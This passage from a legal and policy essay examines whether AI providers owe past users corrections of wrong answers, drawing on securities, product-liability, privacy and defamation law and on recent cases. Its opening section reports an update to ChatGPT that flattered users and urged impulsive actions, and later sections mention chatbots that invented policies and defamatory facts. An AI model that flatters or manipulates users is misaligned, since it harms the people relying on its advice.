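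### The over-agreeable ChatGPT update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. Over the next few days, it said publicly that it had not tested specifically for this behaviour before release, and it promised to tell users more about future updates.

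The withdrawal protected later conversations. The posts described the general problem but didn't identify which of a person's own conversations it had affected. OpenAI had an advantage over a provider whose system has misread a tax rule, because the release dates alone could narrow the search for affected conversations to a few days. But most conversations from those days were probably harmless, and the harmful ones often contained no false statement. If ChatGPT praised a reckless plan to quit a job, for example, a detector would have to judge the quality of the advice without an official rule to compare it with.

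Writing to everyone who used ChatGPT during those days would have sent millions of people a notice they did not need. A less disruptive option would have been a short note above each affected conversation, but anyone who had acted on the advice and never reopened the conversation would have missed it.

Popchanovska and colleagues report that the technology news site CNET put a warning on its AI-written articles, saying their content was under review, after critics found factual errors in them. CNET eventually corrected more than half of the articles, and its parent company, Red Ventures, paused AI-written articles at CNET and other sites. Each article had one public copy, so a correction reached every later reader. An AI assistant gives each user a separate answer, so its provider would have to add a correction to thousands of private conversations.

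### The DoNotPay order

The clearest case of a company having to write to past users is DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer when it produced legal documents and gave advice. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges.

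The FTC's *Decision and Order*, from January 2025, made DoNotPay pay $193,000 and set out how it had to notify customers:

1. DoNotPay had to identify everyone who had newly subscribed between January 1, 2021 and December 31, 2023, as far as its own records allowed.
2. It had to email them a text written by the FTC within 180 days, or within 30 days for anyone it identified later.
3. After a year it had to report on the programme under penalty of perjury, including the number of customers it had identified.

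If DoNotPay failed to send the notices, the FTC would treat that as a continuing violation of the order.

The order shows that a regulator can require such a notice and set a deadline for it. It covers every subscriber from a fixed period, so nobody has to search old conversations to work out whom to notify. But the notice contains little about the advice. Its subject line is "DoNotPay Settlement of FTC False Advertising Case", and the text explains that the FTC considered some of the company's advertising false or unproven, including its claim to work like a human lawyer. It doesn't warn customers that their own legal letters may contain mistakes or suggest having them checked.

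On its website, the FTC nevertheless describes the notice as a warning about the limits of the service's legal features. According to an FTC reply, one commenter in the consultation on the order had asked for more, requesting clear disclaimers that the legal advice could be inaccurate. A careful reader of the email might realise that the advice should be checked, but someone who had sent a faulty demand letter in 2021 would have to make that connection alone, up to four and a half years later. The required report counts the customers DoNotPay identified, but it does not have to include how many opened the email or acted on it.

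### Recalls of AI medical devices

US law treats many AI programs that read scans or measure the body as medical devices, so their makers can use the regular recall procedure for faulty ones.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records up to November 2024. It found 182 recalls of 60 devices, about 6% of the total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement, the faults most like a wrong answer from an assistant, caused 109 of the recalls. Within a year of clearance, 79 of the recalls had occurred, roughly twice the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. That route does not require makers to test a device prospectively on people, and devices with no reported clinical validation had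 more recalls each.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had recalls. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days (about 15 months), and half of the recalls came between about nine months and three years after authorisation. Because these times start on the day the device could go on sale, they show how long doctors might have been using a faulty device, but not how quickly its maker acted once it knew of the fault.

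Makers also publish field safety notices, which tell users about a fault and what to do about it. EU rules require these notices, and national regulators post them on their websites. Ren and colleagues found 179 separate notices about 39 of the devices on the sites of 18 European countries. Researchers can therefore read what makers told hospitals, but not any notices that AI assistants' providers may have sent to their users.

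A recall notice goes mainly to the hospital or clinic that uses the device, so a patient whose scan the device misread last year depends on someone there rechecking the old results. The two studies count devices and units, not patients, so they can't show how often anyone does this.

### Notices that leave no record

Incidents mostly reach the public databases through news reports, lawsuits and regulators' announcements. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that this makes court cases and fines look more common than they are and hides much of what companies do internally. The databases can miss notices to customers for the same reason. If a software firm wrote to tell 40 business customers that its assistant had given wrong answers about a product, journalists would probably not hear of it, and the customers might prefer to keep it quiet too.

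A message to millions of users is harder to miss, because recipients would post it online within hours. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that large consumer services seldom send such notices, but it is very weak evidence about what suppliers to businesses do.

News coverage also favours answers that were wrong from the start. The answers from Air Canada, New York City and Cursor were all false when the systems gave them, like variant (a) of the tax example. None of the cases above involves an answer that was right when given but later became wrong, like variant (b). Such answers certainly exist, but journalists have less to expose and lawyers have less to pursue because nobody made a mistake in giving them.

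Records may leave out a company's response. The AI Incident Database's four-sentence summary of the Cursor case, *Incident 1039*, includes the invented policy and the cancellations but not Truell's correction. In medicine, where reporting is partly compulsory, Ren and colleagues found neither a matching problem report nor a safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they searched by name and may have missed some. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so their figures would omit any faulty program that a maker fixed silently.

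The incident databases could reduce the gap by adding a field for whether the company told earlier users. Journalists might then ask about it more often, but companies would still choose what to disclose.

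## What the law now asks of AI providers after an answer is given

No general rule in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States expressly requires an AI provider to correct what its assistant told past users. Several laws do apply after an answer is given, but most require the company to fix its system, pay someone it has injured or report to a government. A few come close to requiring a message to the person who got the answer, usually for one kind of harm or information.

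### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits (Annex III).

The European Commission's *Article 20* page sets out the duties of a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system breaks the EU AI Act. The provider must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform distributors and, where applicable, importers and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Because "reason to consider" is enough, a provider gains little by avoiding evidence that its system breaks the Act.

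Providers' duty to notify deployers under Article 20 does not extend to past personal users, because the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a recruitment system turns out to be faulty, the provider would inform the employer that used it, but Article 20 does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants. A recall under the Act means taking the system back or out of service. It does not withdraw outputs the system has already produced.

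These duties probably would not apply to the assistant in the tax example anyway. A system that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for a benefit is high-risk, but a general assistant that answers a question about a tax credit usually is not, because the classification depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose. Article 50 does apply to ordinary assistants. It requires providers to make clear at the first interaction that the user is dealing with an AI, but this duty does not extend to later errors.

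Article 72 would help providers of high-risk systems learn of mistakes. It requires them to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*). A provider could do that by tracking error rates, without recording who received which error.

Neither duty has practical effect yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules to July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 20. These sections will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027 and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028. Article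 72 is in a later chapter that the delay doesn't cover, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

### When software counts as a product

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. In the United States, the post-sale duty to warn also comes from this law, so the duty can apply to an AI provider only if courts treat its assistant as a product.

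The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, and its recitals (the explanatory introduction) mention AI systems. It covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

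The new directive also lengthens the period for which a manufacturer is responsible for its product. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and this was within their control. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug in May and a dosing app still gives the old figure in June, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the app was correct when it went on sale in January.

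A patient who wrote down a dose in March, when it was correct, and took it in June has a harder case. The directive's recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product, giving the content of media files and e-books as examples. A court might decide that the harm came from information alone. It might also find the app defective for having no way to alert existing users, since the directive's test is the safety that people are entitled to expect.

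The directive would not help the user in the tax example. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. It provides for damages but not for orders to notify anyone, and according to its recitals it does not itself oblige manufacturers to supply updates. In variant (c), the provider replaces the model, but a product is not defective merely because a better version exists.

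Since December 2024, another EU law, the General Product Safety Regulation, has required companies that recall a consumer product or issue a safety warning to directly notify every affected consumer they can identify. But the regulation defines a product as an "item", which may not include an online assistant, and it covers safety rather than financial harm.

American courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. They have traditionally described products as physical articles and services as human performance, and they have not held accountants or doctors liable without fault. Advice about a tax credit looks much like an accountant's service. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the distinction between products and services suits AI badly. Sharkey would have courts allow a product claim when something exposes society to "grave, widespread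 harm", which would include AI because of the scale of the damage it can do.

If courts agreed, the post-sale duty and its four conditions would apply to AI. Sharkey compares AI developers to drug makers, who must revise a drug's label as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard. Trials cannot reveal every risk, since many more people, with more varied bodies, take the drug once it is on sale. AI mistakes also come to light in use, so a company should have to keep looking for them after it has tested its model and filed the results. Her argument is strongest for dangerous advice. A misread tax rule may affect thousands of people, but it is hardly the kind of serious hazard she has in mind.

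The Ninth Circuit took a narrower view of products in *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. The court held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check the text. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. An AI answer about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia's text, but it is generated by software.

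In 2025 a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge allowed product claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in it. Under that approach, a wrong answer might not be a product defect, but the lack of any way to notify users about it might be. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

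Congress could decide the matter by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, create a federal right to sue over defective design and missing warnings, and restrict contract terms that waive liability. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which would cover the tax example. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

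### Corrections of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a rule that closely resembles a duty to send correction notices. Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected. Article 19 then requires the organisation that controls the data to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. A recipient can be an individual as well as a company.

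Suppose an assistant falsely tells 40 users that a named dentist has lost her licence, and the dentist gets the provider to correct the claim. The 40 users are arguably recipients, so the provider would have to write to those it could find. Lawmakers were probably thinking of organisations that pass records to one another, but the wording is broad enough to cover chatbot users.

Complaints about false chatbot statements have so far focused on the systems themselves. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. In March 2025 it complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had described as convicted of murdering two of his sons. The invented story included real details, such as the name of his home town. Citing the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate,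 noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the statement and adjust the model. Such an order would protect Holmen from later answers but would not inform anyone who had already read the story.

Article 19 is also hard to apply to a language model. The provider would have to search stored conversations for versions of the same claim, and could argue that this involves disproportionate effort.

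The rule does little to help a user who got bad tax advice, because an income limit is not information about a person. The conclusion that a particular user qualifies for a tax credit seems closer to personal data, but it probably isn't personal data either. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Dutch residence permits, that a legal analysis is not itself personal data even when it contains some. The user's salary would still be personal data.

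### Who makes a chatbot's statement

German courts have gone further than most in holding companies responsible for AI statements. In LG München I (2026), a publishing house and its subsidiary brought a complaint before the regional court in Munich. They could not use the GDPR because it protects only natural persons. In January 2026, searches for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested, had produced an AI summary that began with "Yes" and connected the publisher with firms that lure people into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

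The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still returned a similar summary, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. By the April hearing, the summary had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

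Under earlier German case law, the operator of a search engine is liable for other people's content only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court gave three reasons, which PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out, for treating AI summaries differently:

- Google's summary presented the results in its own words and structure.
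- It contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- The publishers could not have sued anyone else, because no other website had made those claims.

The court left open whether a provider has to check a summary before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained. Once someone complains, the provider cannot limit itself to obvious violations, because it can compare the summary with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this rule may matter more to search companies than whose statement the summary is. The rule would give providers a reason to investigate complaints, and any duty to correct has to start with an investigation.

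The order covers only future conduct. Google may not repeat the claims and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ban is not limited to Germany. Google does not have to tell people who saw the summaries in January that they were false, and the publishers had not asked for that. German law sometimes entitles the victim of a false factual claim to a retraction if the claim continues to do harm. But that right belongs to the person the claim was about, so someone who decided not to order a book because of the summary could not demand a retraction.

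Other German courts have reached related results on different legal grounds. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), sees the Munich ruling converging with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case concerned a chatbot on the website of a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the chatbot falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The court held them responsible and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, a defence that also failed for Moffatt's airline. It prohibited the false claims but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

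A Berlin court reached the opposite result on June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a trademark owner argued that the search operator was responsible because it controls the algorithms and creates new content. The court rejected the claim. According to Grünecker, it reasoned that users understand AI summaries as digests of other websites and that the operator merely supplies the technical framework.

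The Berlin and Hamm decisions are compatible, since Hamm concerned a company's chatbot describing its staff, a much clearer case than Berlin's search summary about somebody else's trademark. The Berlin and Munich decisions are harder to reconcile, though the claims differed and the Munich summary contained statements that no source had made. The Munich judgment is a preliminary injunction that Google can appeal, so the law could still change. A provider has less room to use the Berlin argument if its assistant answers from training alone, without displaying sources.

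### Careless statements in English and American law

The United Kingdom has no statute on liability for AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on how existing English law would apply. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind courts, though they may well consult it.

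The taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the risk, with negligence law filling the gaps. The law firm Slaughter and May explains on its blog that a court applying negligence law would look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, and would not treat a false chatbot answer as negligent in itself. This leaves little room for a duty to correct in variant (a) if the provider took proper care before March. The answer would be wrong but not negligent, so the user would need some other basis for requiring a message in April.

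Providers of general assistants have a further defence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is unlikely to count as "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. A business that presents a chatbot as communicating with its authority probably is making one. A provider that labels output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed it is less exposed to liability, but it may still have implied something about its tool's accuracy.

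The taskforce considers that a company may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already taken steps to send out updates that address risks of harm. It draws on *Tulip Trading v. Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that Bitcoin's software developers owed duties to bitcoin owners because they controlled changes to the code.

If the same reasoning applied to correction notices, a provider that had sent them for a year might be liable when it failed to send one, while a provider that never started might not be. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this gives companies a perverse incentive not to start, but thinks they will be more afraid of the consequences of not updating. This is plausible for software that can injure people, but less convincing for financial loss, where English courts are slower to find a duty of care and a company might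 reasonably conclude that silence is safer.

English law already requires people negotiating a contract to tell each other when something they said stops being true. In *With v. O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully told the buyers that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed four months later, the practice had almost no income. The Court of Appeal let the buyers cancel the deal because the doctor should have told them. The same rule could apply to an airline whose chatbot describes a refund policy that changes before the customer buys a ticket. It would not apply to an AI provider whose user takes its advice and buys a course from someone else.

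The taskforce also considered cases where a company has not kept the records that would show how its system caused a loss. Courts can draw inferences against the company or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This gives providers a legal reason to keep conversations that some users would rather delete.

In the United States, a user who lost money on a wrong answer would probably sue for negligent misrepresentation. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. It limits liability to a small group whom the supplier meant to guide or knew would receive the information. A provider can object that it did not intend to guide any particular transaction. The user can reply that the assistant had details of the course, the fee and the salary, so its answer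 was far more specific than a newspaper article about the credit.

Whichever argument prevails, section 552 concerns the care a company took before and while it gave the information. Section 551 contains the duty to speak up later, but it does not apply to a provider that has no part in the purchase of the course. As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no American decision comparable to the Canadian and Hamm rulings. Pending American lawsuits allege that chatbots practised law or medicine without a licence, defamed people or damaged users' mental health.

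### Incident reports that go to the state

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours.

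These laws are about catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reportable incidents include injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over one. An answer that misread a tax credit would not qualify, even if it cost thousands of families money. The reports go to officials, not to the people affected. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

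The two laws show that legislatures are willing to set deadlines of hours or days for reporting problems with AI systems. Under each law, the reports go to a single office with a known address, so providers don't have to find the affected users.

### Section 230 and compelled corrections

Providers would raise two objections to an American law requiring correction notices. One is based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum from lawsuits over its users' posts, but it does not protect a service from lawsuits over material it helped to create.

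An assistant composes its answers, so its provider looks like a creator, much as Google did to the Munich court. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Providers can argue that their systems rearrange other people's text, and that argument is most plausible for a search summary that follows its sources closely. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

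Even if Section 230 protected the original answer, it might not protect the provider's later silence. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a networking website for models knew that two men were using it to find victims and did not warn its members. The men drugged and raped her. The Ninth Circuit let her sue because a warning would not have required the company to remove or edit anything a user had posted. Like that warning, a correction notice is a company's own message about something it knows. Section 230 would be a stronger defence against a law that made the provider monitor or rewrite other people's material.

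The other objection is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts give the government more leeway to require commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply that standard to a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, which many of the centres opposed.

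Regulators have made companies correct themselves under these principles. For decades, advertisements had claimed that the mouthwash Listerine protected against colds. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the manufacturer to state in future advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats. The court struck out the opening words the FTC wanted, "Contrary to prior advertising", because it saw no need for a confession in that case. An order to an AI provider might similarly have to be limited to the correct facts, without an admission of fault. The DoNotPay notice did not test this because the company had agreed to send it.

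The Listerine claims were advertising, however, whereas an assistant's answer is the service itself. If courts treat such answers as ordinary speech, the closer precedent is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Justice Brennan added that the decision did not address laws that let people who have proved a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech, and the Florida judge in *Garcia* declined, at that stage of the case, to hold that it was.

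A notice requirement would be easiest to defend in variant (b), because the new income limit is public record. In variants (a) and (c), a court could hardly call the notice uncontroversial until a judge or the tax authority had settled what the rule meant.

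## Arguments for and against a duty, and forms it could take

Existing law seldom requires a provider to write to people who got wrong advice, so supporters of a general duty have to argue for a new one. Securities cases are a natural place to start, because judges have spent decades deciding when an old statement must be corrected or updated.

### The securities tests applied to the tax credit

The Third Circuit's exception for a company that misread a vital piece of data is the easiest to apply to AI advice. An assistant that answers "yes, the credit applies" implies that it has read the rule correctly. In variant (a) it misread the rule, so the provider would owe a correction once it learned of the error. In variant (b) the assistant read the rule correctly in March, so the provider would owe no correction under this exception. Variant (c) falls under the exception only if someone establishes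 that the old model misread the rule. A new model's disagreement does not establish that, just as a doubtful internal memorandum did not oblige HealthCare Compare to speak.

Whether the March answer still counts as current in June depends on what a reasonable user would expect. Investors know that a company will soon publish another report, which replaces the last one, but nothing replaces a saved chat. The user also mentioned that the course starts in June, so the provider has better evidence than most companies of how long people will rely on its statement. However, a reasonable user knows that tax rules change and that software companies rarely write to people about old questions. Judge Alito's test is partly circular here, as it was for investors, because as long as no provider sends notices, nobody expects them, and a test based on expectations will not require them.

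A provider can change those expectations by how it describes its product. Similarly, in English negligence law, the scope of a chatbot's duty will depend heavily on what its provider says it can do, according to Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care*.

Alito's other exception covered fundamental changes, such as the collapse of a merger. The May statute is an equally drastic change for a household just above the new income limit, which no longer qualifies for the credit, but it doesn't affect a household far below the limit. A workable version of the test would therefore cover only changes that reverse the answer for the particular user, and not a cut in the credit from $500 to $480.

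A duty to update is also easier to justify when the company controls what its statement describes. Quaker set its own debt guideline, while Burlington could not dictate its earnings. A general assistant's answer about tax law resembles Burlington's forecast, since the provider does not write the law. An airline whose chatbot describes the airline's refund policy is closer to Quaker, because the airline sets the policy and knows about a change before any customer does.

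Finally, a company can end its duty by withdrawing the statement. Providers try to do this in advance through their terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* quotes OpenAI's warning that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". Because the warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, it gives the user no reason to doubt the March answer in particular. A specific withdrawal could be short: "Please don't rely on the March 3 answer about the training credit. Check the current rule before you pay." The provider would not have to work out the right answer, so this would suit variant (c), where the provider may know only that two models disagree. But people find a bare retraction harder to use than one with a replacement.

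### Where the comparison breaks down

A company can correct a public statement for everyone by issuing another. An assistant gives thousands of differently worded answers in private, which are harder to correct. Privacy also strengthens the case for correction, because no analyst or journalist can see the mistake and point it out. *Wayport* and the Stiefel case, two of the few that investors won outright, both involved reassurances given directly to the person misled. But the defendants in both were buying shares from that person, and an AI provider usually has no stake in the user's purchase.

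Share prices can also protect investors in a way that has no equivalent for AI users. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors presume that they had relied on a public misstatement if they bought at a market price that reflected it, even if they had never read the statement. A correction can also reach investors through the price. Professional traders read it, the price moves, and an investor who missed the announcement pays a fairer price. An AI user about to enrol on a course has to receive the correction, understand it and act on it.

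The most important difference is intent. Rule 10b-5 punishes fraud, while most wrong AI answers are errors that no employee intended or even saw. A guilty state of mind can arise only later, if someone at the company learns of the error and decides to keep quiet. Even then, the company avoids some cost and embarrassment but does not profit from the user's mistake as Stiefel profited from Finnerty's. A rule against fraud would not cover nearly all bad AI advice, so scholars have looked for other grounds for a duty.

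### Three accounts of what providers owe

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue from harm to society. They worry less about spectacular fabrications than about what they call careless speech, meaning confident and plausible answers that contain small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or misleading references. They expect such answers to gradually degrade science, education and public knowledge. They found that EU law contains few duties to tell the truth, most of which bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions. They propose a new duty on providers to minimise careless speech by aligning models with ground truth and drawing on a wider range of sources.

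The duty they outline concerns how companies design their systems. It would make variant (a) rarer, but it would not inform someone who had already received the misreading, and it would not address variant (b), in which the answer was true. One of their arguments supports contacting past users. They call language models "incidental truth tellers" because nobody consistently checks the training data against the facts. They argue that eliminating errors before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, which may be impossible to create. Assistants that search official sources are less exposed to this criticism than the models of 2024. But if some errors will always get through, a law that covers only design leaves out the people who receive them.

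Jane Bambauer's 2023 essay *Negligent AI Speech* begins with people physically injured by wrong answers. Their negligence claims would fail unless the AI company owed them a duty of care, and Bambauer expects courts to decide whether it did by choosing an analogy. Margot Kaminski lists the possible analogies in a review for Jotwell. If AI output is like a book, the company should not be liable, just as the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia was not. If it is like professional advice in a specialised field such as medicine, the duty may be higher. Bambauer also compares AI systems to "wandering precocious children" whose parents may be liable for supervising them negligently.

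Bambauer advises courts to start by presuming that AI output is "the same as Google search results or mass media products", according to *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of the essay by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. Under that presumption, a provider would owe past users nothing. The supervision analogy points toward a duty, since Bambauer suggests, in Kaminski's account, that it might lead courts to examine how a developer finds and reduces recurring harms. A provider that knew its assistant kept misreading the same rule would then have trouble defending its silence. Bambauer does not treat any analogy as reliable, and warns in the essay's introduction, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, that the existing rules could prove too broad, too narrow or both. Those rules also deal with physical harm, so they would help someone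 who takes a wrong drug dose more than someone who loses a tax credit.

Lange's account of developers as fiduciaries comes closest to a duty toward past users. In Lange's view, a party becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for another, and a company can do this by offering a product that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests, whatever its terms say. The product's purpose, how much users disclose to it and how long they are meant to use it all affect the strength of the undertaking. Lange thinks the developer of an ordinary assistant becomes a fiduciary to someone who has used it for months and entrusted it with personal context.

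The developer then owes users a duty of candour, including advance notice of material changes, reasons they can understand, and time to leave. Lange's evidence that silent changes do harm comes from Replika, a companion app. After an undisclosed update, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold.

In variant (c), candour would mean telling the user about the new model before the switch in May, so that the user could ask again. The measures Lange lists would not reveal that the March answer was wrong, but Lange's definition of candour is broader and covers "material facts the beneficiary needs to know to protect her interests". A known error in advice that someone is about to act on fits that definition at least as well as a change of model does. A duty to correct therefore follows from Lange's premises, though Lange does not draw this conclusion. A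 duty to update follows less clearly, because investment advisers owe one only to clients with whom they have an ongoing arrangement, and the provider may never have agreed to monitor the tax code for changes.

Other writers doubt that one label fits every assistant. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, places systems on a spectrum, from products marketed in roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed. The provider of a product sold as a virtual accountant would owe users more than the provider of a general chatbot. Lange also acknowledges Lina Khan and David Pozen's 2019 objections to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. Khan and Pozen doubted that anyone could enforce such duties at scale and feared that the label would displace stronger regulation.

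### The missing proposal, and its neighbours

Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed a general duty to update AI advice. Existing proposals mostly concern the system itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats a list of five "deployment corrections" that a developer can make after release: restricting certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses, or shutting the model down. These steps affect future use but don't correct earlier answers. Eugene Volokh's idea of "notice-and-blocking", which Kaminski also mentions, would have a company block a false statement after someone reports it, but this would protect only later readers.

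Design advice has the same gap. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) includes guidelines for designers to make it easy to recover when a system is wrong and to inform users when the system "adds or updates its capabilities". Neither covers an answer the user has already left with.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) addresses variant (c) more directly. It examines cases where an updated system gives a different output for the same input and the user cannot tell why. A doctor who has learned when to trust a diagnostic tool may keep trusting it in the same way after an update has changed its weaknesses. Ferrario and Hatherley want companies to disclose changes that matter to such users, but a notice that the tool has changed would not identify the patients whom the earlier version misjudged.

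The closest legislation to a duty to update advice is a New York bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). It would bar a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for materially misleading or incorrect information that costs a user money. The business would escape liability if it corrected the information and substantially or completely cured the harm within 30 days of notice. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) page listed the bill as still in an Assembly committee in early 2026.

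Air Canada received Moffatt's screenshot on February 5, 2023, so under such a law it would have had until about March 7 to make up the fare difference. A C$200 coupon would not have been enough. The bill would give a company a good reason to compensate one customer quickly, but would not require it to look for others who got the same answer. It would probably not cover variant (b), because the information was correct when the chatbot gave it.

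### Objections and replies

If the duty begins only when a provider knows of an error, providers have a reason not to check. The usual solution is to start the duty when the provider has reason to know of the error, as the rule on post-sale warnings does. Lange treats avoidable ignorance as a breach in itself and would require a provider that calls monitoring too expensive to show its cost models to independent reviewers allowed to publish their findings.

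A problem with this reply is that almost any error looks discoverable in hindsight, because a provider that ran a million tests could always have run one more. A narrower rule would require a provider to investigate specific, credible reports, such as the tax lawyer's letter in April, and would treat the provider as knowing whatever a competent investigation would have found. The rule would not cover errors that nobody reports, though providers can make reporting easier. Kelley and colleagues found that people responded well to being told they could flag results they believed were wrong.

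**Privacy.** A provider can correct old advice only if someone keeps the old conversations, which may describe illnesses, debts and marriages. Some rules and proposals already provide for limited storage. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves propose that producers of language models keep search records for a limited time so that people defamed by a model can prove it. Six months of storage would cover the time from the March answer to the June payment, but not to the tax return the following spring.

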